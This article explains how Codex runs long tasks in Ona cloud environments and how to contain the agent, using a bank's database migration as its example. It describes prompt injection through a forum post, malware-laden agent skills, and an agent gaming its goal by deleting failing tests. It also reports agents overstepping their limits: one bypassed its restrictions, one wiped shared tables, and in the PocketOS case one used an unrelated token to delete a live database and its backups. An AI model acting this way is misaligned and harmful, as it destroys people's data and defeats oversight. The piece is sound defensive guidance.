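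Administrators decide which models their developers can use and how much those models can reason. They can also turn off Goal mode, which is on by default. Long goals depended on the user's connection in the Codex app of June 2026, but they don't in Ona because the harness runs on a machine in the cloud.

Sharing one runner among many agents has sometimes caused conversations to stall. Until a fix in late September 2026, a cancelled Codex request could stall other agents' conversations for 10 to 30 minutes. A fix in October addressed conversations that stalled when they resumed after a container repair. An overnight upgrade might still succeed despite a half-hour stall, but stalls like these are a bigger problem for a developer waiting for an answer.

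Ona also narrowed access to Codex. On 25 November 2026, Ona's documentation page *Codex Agent* still listed the feature as available on the Core plan, which Ona had aimed at individuals and small teams. By 30 November, Ona required the Enterprise plan to start new Codex sessions from the dashboard. This makes little difference to the bank, which already needed the Enterprise plan to put a runner in its own cloud.

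## How does a task continue after the laptop is closed?

Suppose the bank now takes on a bigger job than the library upgrade, moving the payments service to a different database. This means rewriting hundreds of files and converting a large set of invented test payments. A developer starts Codex on Ona at 5 p.m. on Thursday, expecting the job to take about 24 hours, and closes the laptop.

The harness, the code and the tests are all on a VM in the bank's cloud, so closing the laptop doesn't stop the job. Whether the job is still running on Friday morning depends on other factors, and "persistent" can refer to any of four of them.

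### What can persist

The remote machine can keep running. If it stops, every program on it ends, including the database server and a conversion script that may be 60% of the way through the test payments.

The disk can keep its contents when the machine stops. If it doesn't, the bank loses whatever the agent hasn't already sent elsewhere, such as edited code, converted data and installed tools. Codex cloud's 12-hour cache didn't help with this.

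The conversation with the agent can also survive after the laptop is closed. If only the files survive, the reasons for the changes are lost. A new session might find 200 changed files, have to guess which changes were deliberate, and perhaps retry an approach the agent had already ruled out. For office work, the conversation can matter more than the saved files. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, a guide to how one user, Jason Liu, works with Codex on material such as transcripts and spreadsheets, claims that Codex "gives work somewhere to live". Much of what Codex keeps is context that Liu would otherwise have to explain again.

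Finally, the agent can resume its plan. This is easy to miss because the other three can hold while the job makes no progress. Even with all its files and a full transcript, the machine does nothing until the harness calls the model again to continue the task. If the machine restarts at 2 a.m. and the harness doesn't make that call, the developer will find it idle at 9 a.m.

### The life of an Ona environment

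By default, a new environment stops after 30 minutes without activity, according to Ona's *Environment timeout*. Users can choose one, three or eight hours instead, or no timeout, unless their organisation has set a lower maximum. Ona tracks activity in five-minute intervals, so an environment that becomes idle at 2:00 may stop around 2:35.

A running agent counts as activity, so the migration doesn't time out when the developer goes home. But background programs, file changes and heavy processor use don't count. Suppose the agent starts a six-hour data conversion in the background and ends its turn. The environment now looks idle, and Ona may stop it with about a tenth of the conversion done. To prevent this, Ona provides a keep-alive command that watches a program and signals activity every five minutes until the program finishes. The agent has to know about the command, so it would help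 if the payments team mentioned it in AGENTS.md.

An agent that stops to ask a question is probably in a similar position, since Ona counts a session as active only while it is executing a task. If the developer is asleep, the machine may well be off by the time they answer.

Stopping the VM leaves everything on its disk in place. Ona's *Persistent storage* lists the repository with its changes, the home directory, installed packages and files anywhere else. Running programs end because the VM loses what was in its memory. After a restart, the database server has to be started again, and the conversion script can continue only from whatever it had written to disk. Google Cloud's *Agent-optimized development* describes an alternative for Google's own cloud workstations. An idle workstation can be suspended instead of shut down, and it later resumes with its terminal sessions and the agent's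 state intact.

Rebuilding the Dev Container erases more than stopping the machine does. A team might rebuild halfway through the migration because the new database needs another tool in the container. Ona keeps the repository folder but recreates most other files from the image. If the test database stores its files in the container but outside that folder, the rebuild can erase the payments converted overnight. The team can prevent this with a bind mount, a setting that keeps a chosen folder outside the container.

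Once an environment has been stopped for three days, Ona archives it by default and emails the user, who can restore it. Enterprise administrators can set this period to between one and 30 days. On the Core plan, Ona deletes the environment four days after archiving it, according to Ona's *Archive & auto-delete*, while Enterprise customers can choose a different delay or turn deletion off. Deletion is permanent, so if a Core customer's environment stops on the first day of a ten-day holiday, the developer will return to only the work the agent had already sent to the code-hosting service.

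| Event | Running programs | Files in the repository folder | Other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's laptop closes | Continue | Stay | Stay |
| The environment stops | End | Stay | Stay |
| Someone rebuilds the Dev Container | End | Stay | Mostly recreated from the image |
| Ona archives the environment | Ended already | Stay | Stay |
| Ona or a user deletes the environment | Ended already, or end now | Lost | Lost |

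### Keeping the files when the machine is replaced

If a VM has a single disk, that disk holds both the operating system and the agent's work, so when the VM is beyond repair, saving the work means recovering the disk. Ona's *Dual disk* describes a two-disk option for Enterprise customers on supported runners. The system disk holds the operating system and the files the VM needs to boot. The data disk holds the repository, including the agent's uncommitted changes, and the Dev Container's stored layers and build output.

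If the bank's VM fails during the night, the runner can create another one and attach the old data disk to it, or rebuild the disk from a backup. The code is at the same path on the new VM as it was on the old one. On Google Cloud, a customer can also let a stopped environment restart in a different group of data centres when the original group has run out of machines.

The programs still have to start again, because neither disk preserves what was in memory. The new VM may also have a different private network address. If the bank's firewall uses that address to decide whether the agent can reach an internal service, the agent could restart with all its files but be unable to connect to the service.

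Separate disks could also ease the security problem with long-lived machines, since the bank could in principle replace the operating system without losing the work. But in November 2026, Ona was still telling customers to create new environments to get the latest fixes.

### "Ephemeral" or "persistent"?

OpenAI wrote in June that Ona provides "secure, persistent environments". But Ona's own product introduction uses the word "ephemeral" and describes environments that developers create from a branch, work in, and then discard.

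The two descriptions mostly concern different periods. An environment persists throughout a task because its disk survives each stop, but Ona builds a new environment from the project's settings for each new task. OpenAI's September release of reusable cloud environments fits the same pattern. VeitB listed the repository, dependencies, scripts and settings as what would already be in place, all of which a team prepares before the agent starts. OpenAI likewise explains that a template for the sandboxes it hosts for outside developers saves the configuration, not a running workspace.

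Ona recommends a fresh environment per task for agents, arguing that new ones start fast enough to make persistence unnecessary. It recommends persistent environments to human developers for longer tasks. This advice partly conflicts with OpenAI's reason for buying Ona, which was to support agents whose tasks are getting longer. An agent that spends 24 hours on a database migration has more in common with a developer on a longer task than with the agents Ona had in mind.

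### When the conversation outgrows the model

Even if the machine never stops, the migration will produce far more text than the model can take in at once, a limit called the context window. Codex therefore has to compact the session, which OpenAI's *Prompting* describes as summarising the relevant information and discarding less relevant details. Codex can do this repeatedly, so a session can last many times longer than the context window alone would allow.

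Each round of compaction leaves something out. At six in the evening the agent may have learned that one payment type needs special treatment, and by four in the morning, after several rounds, that fact may be gone. When OpenAI's servers do the compacting, the result is encrypted and, according to OpenAI, not intended for people to interpret, so a developer can't open the summary to check whether the special case is still in it.

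Files are a good defence because compaction doesn't change them. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* advises users to have Codex work in checkpoints and keep a short progress log. If the agent writes the special case into that log, it can reread it overnight, and the developer can read it too.

Git, which most teams use to track their code, also helps preserve the agent's work. A commit is a saved snapshot of the project with a message explaining what changed. If the agent commits after each part of the migration that passes its tests, anyone can return to a version that worked. A new commit exists only on the environment's disk, so the agent also has to push it, which means copying it to the service that hosts the code. The pushed commit survives even if Ona deletes the environment.

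### Goal mode

Notes and commits preserve the work, but the agent also has to keep going. In an ordinary session, Codex stops when the model replies without requesting another action, as it did after repairing the invoice. In a long migration, the model may well convert the first tenth of the files and then reply that it has made good progress, which would stop Codex before the migration is finished.

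When goal mode first appeared, Willison (2026) explained in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that Codex automatically adds a prompt at the end of a turn, so the loop continues until the model judges the goal complete or the session has used up its budget of tokens, the small units in which models process text. Codex adds a different prompt when the budget runs out. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported that OpenAI released the feature generally on 21 May 2026, after a few weeks as an experiment, and promised that it would keep working "even across hours or days".

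Codex uses the text of the goal as both its starting instruction and its test of completion. "Improve the payments service" gives Codex no way to tell when it has finished. A better goal would name the new database, require every existing test to pass on it, and forbid changes to the tests themselves. Without that last condition, an agent could meet the goal by deleting failing tests. OpenAI recommends stating what Codex shouldn't change, which commands prove progress, and what should make it pause.

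Goal mode and compaction don't always work well together. Vaughan's *Goal Mode* (2026), a July post on a blog about Codex, listed a known fault in which Codex could lose the repeated prompt after compacting a long session, so that the agent lost track of its objective. Vaughan's earlier *Codex CLI /goal* (2026) suggested splitting large goals into smaller ones with tighter budgets. This is sensible, but it defeats part of the purpose of goal mode, because somebody or something then has to start each new goal. A fast model can also overshoot its budget before the second prompt arrives, so Vaughan recommended setting a spending limit on the account as well.

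OpenAI tells users to think of a goal as a background task they don't need to monitor, but on the same page it explains how to ask for progress reports and what to do if they become vague. The advice about progress reports is better suited to a 24-hour migration.

### Checking in from somewhere else

On Thursday evening the developer opens Ona's dashboard in a browser at home. The dashboard shows the conversation and the changed files side by side, and if the developer comments on a changed file, the comment goes into the conversation for the agent to act on. According to Ona's *Changelog*, people can read the conversation and the changes even when the environment has stopped, and a conversation recovers automatically after a brief network failure. The agent's work doesn't depend on the developer's connection, so if the connection drops, only the developer's reading is interrupted.

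OpenAI's phone access to Codex depends on a server called a relay. According to OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026), the relay passes messages between the phone and the computer running Codex, and keeps the session in sync across devices without exposing the computer to the public internet. Files and passwords stay on the computer. In one of OpenAI's examples, Codex asks which of two ways to restructure some code it should use, and the user picks one while commuting.

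Since that computer has to stay awake, OpenAI's *Remote connections* suggested using a dedicated, always-on Mac for longer jobs. A user could start a session there from a phone and continue it later on a laptop. The cloud environments of 30 September made the extra Mac unnecessary for work that could run in OpenAI's cloud, because users could steer those tasks from a phone too.

A developer can usually redirect an agent with one message. If the agent is renaming functions that other teams use, the developer can tell it to keep the old names, and it continues with that constraint. But that message is now part of a long conversation, and Codex might drop it when it later compacts the conversation. A rule that has to hold until Friday afternoon is safer in the goal itself, which users can edit while the agent works. Users can also ask for a summary in a side chat without interrupting the main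 task.

People who used Codex from the command line had fewer ways to monitor a long run. Vaughan noted that they had to check the terminal now and then during a 14-hour run, with no web dashboard or phone notifications.

### What an interruption costs over 24 hours

Machines fail, networks drop and passwords expire. Suppose the migration has a 1% chance of interruption in each hour, and that each hour is independent of the others. The figure is an assumption, chosen to show how the risk adds up. The chance of getting through one hour is 0.99, so the chance of getting through 24 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 24 times:

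0.99^24 ≈ 0.79

About one run in five is interrupted, then, even though any given hour is 99% safe.

How much this matters depends on what survives. Take the worst case, in which an interruption destroys everything and the job starts again at once. Let E(n) be the average time needed to complete n hours in a row. To get there, the agent must first complete n − 1 hours, then work one more, and 1% of the time that last hour sends it back to the beginning:

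E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + 0.01 × E(n)

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives E(n) = (1/0.99^n − 1)/0.01. A 24-hour task therefore takes 27.3 hours on average, including 3.3 hours added by interruptions. Most runs lose nothing, but a first attempt that fails typically loses about 12 hours of work and can lose nearly 24.

Now suppose the agent saves a checkpoint every hour from which it can continue. An interruption costs at most an hour of work, and the average total falls to 24.2 hours. The difference grows quickly for longer jobs:

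| Length of the job | Chance of no interruption | Average time without checkpoints | With one every 4 hours | With one every hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 79% | 27.3 hours | 24.6 hours | 24.2 hours |
| 3 days | 48% | 106 hours | 73.8 hours | 72.7 hours |
| 7 days | 18% | 441 hours | 172 hours | 170 hours |

Checkpoints cut the average time to finish a week's work from more than 18 days to about a week, even if the machine is no more reliable.

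Saving too often can take more time than it recovers. A commit takes seconds, but copying a large test database might take five minutes. Copying it every hour would add two hours to the 24-hour job and save only about 20 minutes of repeated work compared with copying it every four hours.

The calculation also assumes that the job restarts immediately. If the migration stops at one in the morning and nobody notices until nine, the bank loses eight hours on top of any repeated work. Ona automatically stops agent runs that lose their runner or stop making progress, so a dead run doesn't appear active, but stopping a run does not resume it. For an overnight job, an automatic restart may save more time than frequent checkpoints.

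Real interruptions aren't independent either. If the disk fills up at hour 15, it will probably fill up at hour 15 of the next attempt too. And a checkpoint is only useful if the agent's record of its work matches the saved data. Suppose a script adds 7% tax to every stored invoice, and the machine fails after the script finishes but before the agent records that it ran. When the agent resumes, it runs the script again, and an invoice that should total 107 euros now totals 114.49. Database programmers avoid this by making each step safe to repeat, for example by having the script mark the invoices it has already changed.

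Ona's disk already gives the migration some of this protection, because its files survive an ordinary stop. But the disk keeps whatever was there when the environment stopped, including a half-written file or a half-converted table, so a commit that passed its tests is a much better place to restart from.

### What builds up on a long-lived machine

The disk keeps the agent's mistakes along with its work. Over 24 hours, an agent may install a library by hand to try something, abandon the idea and forget to remove the library. If the finished code depends on it, the tests pass in that environment but fail wherever the library is missing. Old compiled files can cause the same problem. The disk can also fill up. One of Ona's standard classes has 80 GB, which a few copies of a large test database could use quickly.

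Software on the machine also goes out of date. Ona warns that an existing environment may lack a newly supported model, because making the model available doesn't update the agent installed there. A developer who wants to switch to a better model halfway through a long project may have to move to a new environment.

Errors in the notes are harder to spot than stray files. If the agent writes in its log that the old system rounds payments down, when it actually rounds to the nearest cent, every later step may rely on that error. Compaction may then remove the evidence that would have exposed it, leaving the agent with only the note.

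A fresh environment for each task avoids most of this. As Ona points out, tasks can't then overwrite each other's files, and a failed task can be undone by deleting its environment. Test results are also more reliable on a machine built from the project's own setup files, because they can't depend on something the agent installed earlier and didn't record. Preparing each machine takes time, which Ona reduces by saving copies of prepared environments and keeping some machines already running.

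For the migration, the bank could combine the two approaches by dividing the work into, say, six parts of about four hours, each in its own environment. Each part would start from the previous part's commits, its log and a copy of the converted database, and would end by passing the tests on a clean machine. An agent would then need to keep its machine for only about four hours, and a person or a program could check the log before the next part began. This works as long as the job can be divided. But if the bank needs to run one large simulation for two days to find a fault that appears only after 30 hours, the agent needs the same machine running the whole time.

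## What limits the damage an agent can do in its environment?

An agent left alone on a machine can do a lot of harm in four hours, and even more in 24. It can run nearly any command a developer could, and Bichard (2026) points out in *Don't build a coding agent sandbox*, an article for Ona, that these commands have "real side effects".

The simplest danger is a mistake. During the bank's database migration, the agent might try to clear out old test data before a fresh conversion, get the folder name wrong, and delete the payments it spent the evening converting. Codex partly protects against this by default. According to OpenAI, the folder containing Git's history is read-only even when the agent can write to the project folder. A mistaken command can then destroy the current files but not the committed versions needed to restore them. Any converted payments that nobody had committed would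 be lost.

Another danger comes from other people's code. The migration needs a library for the new database, and that library brings in others. Installing or testing them runs their code, usually with the same access as the agent. If one of them contains code that searches the machine for passwords, the bank can lose them even if the agent does everything right. A human developer faces the same risk, but an agent may install a dozen libraries overnight without a colleague asking where they came from.

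Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or command's output that the agent treats as an instruction. It works because the developer's request, the project's files and the results of commands all reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably tell which parts come from someone it should obey. For example, an agent looking up an error message might find a forum post telling AI agents to send the project's settings file to a certain address, and it might do so.

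Codex's cloud agents have no internet access by default. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, and malware as reasons. When Codex searches the web, it normally uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to hostile text, though OpenAI still tells users not to trust the results.

Harmful code and hostile instructions can also arrive in the same package. People write and share "skills", reusable instructions for agents that often come with scripts. The security company Snyk audited 3,984 skills in February 2026. According to Ona's *Security & Governance for the next era of software*, 37% had security flaws, and 13.4%, or about 530 skills, contained malware distribution and exposed secrets. The audit didn't measure how many people installed a bad skill or how many agents did damage because of one. "Security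 flaws" is also a broad category, and Ona sells protection against such problems. Still, even the smaller figure is more than one skill in eight, a good reason not to let an agent choose its own skills overnight.

### Why a person can't approve every step

On a laptop, Codex asks the developer to approve risky steps. That was fine for the invoice repair, which took four actions. Suppose the migration runs a command every two minutes, or 720 in 24 hours, and only one in twenty needs approval. That makes 36 requests, about one every 40 minutes. If the developer goes to bed at eleven, the agent will probably reach a request before midnight and then wait until morning.

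A developer who stayed up to review the agent's requests wouldn't catch every harmful one. A request to run the tests looks harmless, but nobody is going to read all the code in the tests and their libraries. By the thirtieth request, many people would be approving without reading.

For its own staff, OpenAI has another agent handle many of the approval requests. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Codex sends this reviewer the planned action and the recent context. The reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. Its standard policy covers data theft, searches for credentials, lasting changes that weaken security, and destructive actions. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

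This removes most of the waiting, but the reviewer is also a model and can misjudge a request. It checks only actions that already need approval, so the agent can do anything the sandbox permits without a review. That would probably include deleting the converted payments inside the project folder.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar feature. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* classifies it as a check on individual actions that doesn't replace isolation. Users can also let Claude Code work without asking for permission, but Anthropic tells them to do this only inside a container, a VM or a sandbox around the whole program, because that boundary then has to provide the protection that permission prompts otherwise would.

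### What a sandbox shares with its host

How well a sandbox contains an agent depends largely on what it shares with the host, the machine it runs on. A process-level sandbox, such as the one Codex uses on a laptop, shares almost everything, including the kernel and the installed programs. But it has nothing to boot, so it suits a developer who runs short commands all day.

Containers on the same host normally share its kernel. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* argues that sharing even the kernel is too risky for agents, because one compromised session can reach the files, credentials and network connections of every other container on the host. Cognition has a reason to stress the danger, since it makes the coding agent Devin and says it spent more than a year building VM isolation. But the documentation for Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, an open-source project with no such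 product to sell, also recommends a separate VM and kernel for highly untrusted code.

An attacker who takes over a VM's kernel still has to get through the virtualisation software to reach the host. Vercel's *MicroVM vs container* warns that this software can have flaws too, so escape is still possible. Vercel also points out that containers inside one rented VM share that VM's kernel. Moving containers to the cloud therefore doesn't separate them from each other.

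The extra protection takes more time and memory. *What is Firecracker*, by Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, compares a container that starts in 50 milliseconds with an ordinary VM that takes more than five seconds. MicroVMs, which leave out most of the hardware an ordinary VM simulates, narrow this gap considerably. Docker cites figures for Firecracker, a widely used microVM system, but cautions that other systems differ.

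| Method | Shared with the host | Time to start | Extra memory | Strength of isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level sandbox | Kernel, operating system and installed programs | Nothing to boot | Very little | Depends on complete rules and a sound kernel |
| Container | Kernel | About 50 milliseconds | About 5 MiB | A serious kernel flaw can expose the host and other containers |
| MicroVM | Hardware, through virtualisation software | About 125 milliseconds for Firecracker | Under 5 MB for Firecracker | An attacker must also break through the virtualisation software |
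| Ordinary VM | Hardware, through virtualisation software | More than 5 seconds | More than 300 MiB | An attacker must also break through the virtualisation software |

A five-second start takes up less than a hundredth of one percent of a 24-hour migration's running time, though it would be far too slow for a web service that answers each request in a fraction of a second.

The isolation method determines how hard it is for an agent to break out of its environment, but an agent can also do damage without breaking out, and how much depends on the environment's settings. For example, a VM with open internet access may let an agent leak more data than a process-level sandbox with the network switched off, even if the VM is harder to escape.

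### Why Ona gave each environment its own VM

Ona moved to VMs because human developers wanted access that was risky to give them in containers. From 2020, the company, then called Gitpod, ran their environments as containers on Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. Developers wanted to install software and run Docker, which itself runs containers. The simplest way to allow this was to give them root access (full administrator rights), but doing so in containers that share a kernel could put other users at risk.

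Ona's *We are leaving Kubernetes* describes years of workarounds. The engineers gave developers root-like rights inside the container but not on the host. Files, networking and Docker each needed further fixes, and some tools still didn't work. The engineers also tried microVMs, which improved isolation but made cost a bigger concern.

In October 2024, Gitpod released a new system that gave each developer a separate VM. Its co-founder Weichel claimed that "VMs offer a lot stronger security guarantees than any container ever will", according to DevClass' *Gitpod discontinues “journey of experiments, failures and dead-ends” with Kubernetes*. Gitpod also chose separate VMs because on shared machines, one developer's build could slow down another's editor, and it was hard to scale a VM down when one of its developers logged off while another kept working.

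The bank's agent needs the same freedom as those developers to install a database, start containers and build the payments service. *Ona is the background agent infra Ramp had to build* (Khare and Bichard, 2026) argues that an agent that can't do such things can't check its own work. A very tight sandbox would prevent some damage but also stop much of the migration. With a VM around the whole environment, the bank can let the agent do almost anything inside it.

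If hostile code breaks out of the Dev Container, it reaches a VM that holds only one task. On AWS, Amazon maintains the boundary around that VM, so Ona didn't need to build its own the way Cognition did.

Ona's *Core components* claims that "one developer's environment never affects another's", which is a fair description of the processor, memory and disk. But if two VMs on the bank's network use the same internal database, an agent in one can damage data that the other depends on.

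### Limiting the network

If the forum post persuades the agent to send away the settings file, the VM's own kernel won't prevent it, but a network rule can. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a firewall that lets agents in automated build systems contact only approved sites. This stops an agent from sending data to an attacker's server or downloading a harmful program from an unapproved source. GitHub uses other controls to protect files and the machine that runs the code.

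The payments company Stripe runs its agents on EC2 machines with no internet access and no passwords for live systems, according to Ona's *An engineering leader's guide to background agents*. The agents have full permissions inside those machines, "because the network boundary prevents damage, not the prompt". Stripe merges more than 1,000 agent-written pull requests a week, so a closed network doesn't rule out useful work. But Stripe had already built these machines for its human developers, with the code and services loaded in advance. At a company without that preparation, agents would often fail because they couldn't download what they needed.

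OpenAI's policy for its own staff is less strict. Codex can reach expected sites but not blocked ones such as Pastebin, where anyone can post text. Unfamiliar sites require approval, which an automatic reviewer can give if nobody is available.

With Ona, the VM is in the bank's own cloud network, so the bank's network team can set these limits. AWS describes a design in which all internet traffic passes through a central firewall that inspects and filters it. If the bank blocks internet access altogether, it needs private connections instead. Ona estimates that most of these cost about $7.20 a month each in every group of data centres, plus data charges.

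The firewall can't block everything, because Ona's software needs to reach certain addresses. Ona's *AWS access requirements* lists the management plane and the download sites for the code editor VS Code, including its extension marketplace. Extensions are other people's code, so access to the marketplace brings back a little of the risk from dependencies. An approved site can also receive data the bank never meant to send, since a list of addresses doesn't show whether a message is legitimate.

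In June 2026, Ona listed Datawall, a feature meant to control confidential data leaving an environment, as "coming soon". So when OpenAI announced the purchase, Ona's customers probably had to rely mainly on their own networks to prevent such leaks.

### Blocking commands and programs

Administrators can also forbid particular commands by adding patterns to Ona's *Command deny list*. For example, the pattern "rm *" covers Linux's delete command whenever it is given something to delete. The system checks each command against the list before the agent runs it. If a command matches, the agent gets an error and an instruction not to try again.

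This is a good defence against careless deletion, but the same pattern stops the agent from clearing up its own temporary files. It has no effect on what happens inside an application, so a database script can still delete every payment in a table. New rules apply only to new sessions, so an administrator who adds one during a migration has to restart the migration agent's session before the rule takes effect.

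Customers who use Codex should check whether the deny list applies to it. In November 2026, Ona's *Executable deny list* still described command rules as applying to Ona Agent, which Ona had told customers to replace with Codex. Ona recommends asking the agent to run a forbidden command in a test environment, and a bank would want to run that test before relying on the list.

Veto, part of Ona's Enterprise plan, runs in the VM's kernel and blocks programs that administrators have forbidden, whether the agent or something else tries to start them. In March 2026, Ona reported that a coding agent had bypassed its restrictions without being prompted to. Ona argues that limits should therefore be enforced in a layer the agent can't override.

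A denylist blocks only the dangers someone has anticipated. MITRE's *Executable Denylisting*, an entry in the American research nonprofit's catalogue of defences, warns that such lists need continuous upkeep and may not stop new or unknown attacks. For example, a harmful Java library could get past a denylist because it runs inside Java, which the bank can't forbid without stopping the migration.

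Ona's *Automation guardrails* also describes an optional time limit for scheduled jobs, which stops a malfunctioning agent from running indefinitely. But a 24-hour migration needs a limit longer than 24 hours, and an agent could delete a database in seconds, well before the limit stopped it.

### When the agent has permission

Suppose the invented test payments are in a database elsewhere on the bank's network, and three teams share it. The migration agent has to change that data, so the bank opens a network route to the database and gives the agent a password. Overnight, the agent decides that its conversion has gone wrong. To start again, it empties every table, including those of the other two teams.

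On Friday morning, two teams that had nothing to do with the migration find their test data gone. None of the controls would have prevented this. The agent never left its VM, the firewall allowed the connection because the bank had configured it to, and blocking the database program would also have blocked the migration.

An attacker could deliberately misuse the same access through prompt injection or a harmful library. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs without its own sandbox inside a Dev Container, a malicious project can steal anything available in that container, including Codex's credentials. Anthropic warns that an agent in any sandbox can leak the data it can read if it also has network access, and can damage the project's code if it has write access.

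That code is also supposed to leave the VM. If the agent's pull request adds a harmful library and the reviewer misses it, the library will eventually run in the live payments service, where the agent's sandbox offers no protection.

In the database example, narrower access would have saved the other teams' data. The bank could have given the agent a copy of the test database inside its VM, or a password that allowed changes only to the payments team's tables.

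## How does an agent reach code, tools and company systems?

The agent needed access to the bank's shared test database to do the migration, and the same access let it empty the database. Each permission that helps an agent finish a job also gives it more to break or leak, and the people who grant a permission don't always know everything it gives the agent access to.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to run their businesses. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent was working through the code editor Cursor in the company's staging environment, a copy of the live system for testing changes, when a credential didn't match. To fix this, it decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched the code for a token that would let it do so and found one in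 a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the database's backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours, and heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the newest remaining backup was three months old.

PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Crane, speaking for the company, said Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete live data. A token that worked only for domains could not have deleted the data, whatever the agent decided.

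### One ticket, four systems

Suppose a customer reports through the bank's support form that refunds dated 29 February fail. The form creates a ticket in Jira, the bank's issue tracker, and a developer hands the ticket to Codex on Ona. The agent has to read the ticket, copy the payments code from a private GitHub repository, download the bank's internal libraries from a private package registry, and run the tests against a test database on the bank's network. Once the tests pass, it opens a pull request and comments on the ticket.

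To give an agent access to code, each developer connects their GitHub account to Ona. They can use OAuth, a standard way to give a program access to an account without sharing the password, or paste in a personal access token, a long string that works like a password. The runner uses that credential to clone the repository. According to Ona, the agent then pushes commits and opens pull requests with the credentials of the environment's owner, so GitHub applies that person's permissions.

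This needs no separate setup for agents, and the agent can't reach a repository that the developer can't. But a senior engineer may be able to change hundreds of repositories, when the refund fix requires changing only one. Ona's *GitHub* lists the permissions Ona requests, which cover all the developer's repositories and include editing the files that control GitHub's automated builds. In June 2026, limiting access to selected repositories was still on Ona's roadmap.

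Ona assured customers that agents interact only with repositories someone has opened in an environment, which is true in normal use. But a sample configuration in Ona's *MCP servers* runs a Git command inside the environment to retrieve the GitHub token and pass it to another program. A harmful library could presumably run the same command and use the token to access the developer's other repositories.

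Codex cloud was stricter than Ona here, as its GitHub tokens were short-lived and carried only the permissions each operation required. Yet OpenAI gave control over the scope of credentials as one reason for buying Ona. Ona added support for GitLab, Bitbucket Cloud, Azure DevOps and GitHub servers that customers run themselves, while Codex cloud supported only GitHub's hosted service.

Administrators can turn off the tools that agents use for pull requests and issues. But agents can still push code with Git, so the bank also needs a GitHub rule that protects the main branch.

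### Secrets and network routes

The package registry accepts a token, which Ona can put into the environment when the environment starts. Ona's *How secrets work* explains that a secret can belong to the whole organisation, a project or a single user. Whoever creates the token decides what it permits. If the token belongs to a project, every developer and agent on that project shares one identity, so the registry's own records can't show which of them downloaded a package.

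If two secrets have the same name, the user's overrides the project's, which overrides the organisation's. This could easily give an agent more access than expected. For example, the project's token may allow only downloads, but if the developer has a personal token of the same name that can also publish libraries, the agent gets the personal one.

A secret can arrive as a file or an environment variable. Ona warns that environment variables can leak through lists of running programs, logs and crash reports, and recommends files for passwords and private keys. But many tools accept only environment variables, and code the agent runs can generally read secrets in either form. If the bank replaces a leaked token, running environments receive the new one within two minutes. Programs that read the old value from an environment variable, though, keep it until someone restarts the environment or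 rebuilds the container.

Ona encrypts these secrets in a database and says its employees can't decrypt them. That assurance suggests Ona hosts the database, which seems to conflict with its claim that credentials never reach the management plane. The bank should ask where the secrets are kept before it stores any.

The test database isn't on the public internet, but the agent can reach it because its VM is in the bank's network. Every other program on the VM can use the same route. Ona also supports the company proxies and private security certificates that internal systems often require. The network route doesn't identify who is connecting, so the database checks a password, and the agent gets the permissions of whichever database account it uses.

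### Tools through MCP

The agent reaches Jira through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer tools to agents. A Jira MCP server sends the harness a list of its tools and the inputs each one needs. One tool might read a ticket, and another might add a comment. The harness passes this list to the model. When the model requests a tool, the harness forwards the request to the server, which calls Jira and returns the result.

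According to Ona's *Integrations*, to connect Jira, an administrator first allows it for the organisation, and then the developer signs in to their own Jira account. The agent acts with that developer's permissions, so it can read any confidential tickets the developer can, such as those about fraud investigations.

A team can also configure MCP servers in a file in the repository and block individual tools there by name. An example in OpenAI's documentation instead lists the only two GitHub tools an agent may use, one to search issues and one to read them. A list of permitted tools is safer, because a list of blocked ones would let through a deletion tool that the server added later. Ona rereads the repository's file at the start of each agent run, so an agent that can edit the repository could probably unblock a tool for its next run. Organisation owners can turn MCP off entirely, which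 makes Ona ignore these files.

According to OpenAI, Codex also always asks for approval before using a tool that the server labels as destructive. A deletion tool without that label might not trigger this rule.

OpenAI has also built a way for agents on its own machines to use tools inside a company's network. On 26 June 2026, fifteen days after OpenAI announced the Ona purchase, *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public* (Kurylenko, 2026) explained that companies are often least willing to put their most important MCP servers on the public internet. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes the solution, in which the company runs a small program inside its network. The program opens an outgoing connection to OpenAI, collects waiting requests, forwards them to the internal server and returns the answers, so the company doesn't have to let any incoming connections through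 its firewall.

The tunnel weakens the case that OpenAI needed Ona to reach private systems, but only for systems with an MCP server in front of them. The payments tests need a direct connection to the database, which the tunnel doesn't provide.

### Temporary credentials from an identity token

The agent still needs the test database's password. Suppose the bank keeps it in Secrets Manager, Amazon's store for passwords. The agent could retrieve it with a permanent AWS key, but the bank would then have to protect that key too. OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another, makes the key unnecessary. Ona offers OIDC on its Enterprise plan.

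An administrator sets up the exchange once. They register Ona with AWS as an identity provider, so AWS can fetch the public keys to check Ona's signatures. They then create a role, which is a named set of AWS permissions, and attach a trust policy that sets who can use it. For the refund fix, the role permits reading one password, and the trust policy accepts only environments from the payments project.

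After that, every login follows the same steps, which Ona's *OpenID Connect (OIDC)* and Ona's *AWS OIDC Integration* set out:

1. A program in the environment runs Ona's login command, and Ona issues a signed identity token. It contains the IDs of the environment, project and organisation, the address of the repository, and the name and email of whoever created the environment. In Ona's example the token is valid for an hour.
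2. The command sends the token to AWS, which checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token is meant for AWS.
3. AWS compares the organisation and project in the token with the trust policy. A token from the bank's marketing website project would fail here.
4. AWS issues temporary credentials for the role, valid for an hour by default.
5. The command saves the credentials in the environment, and the agent uses them to read the database password.

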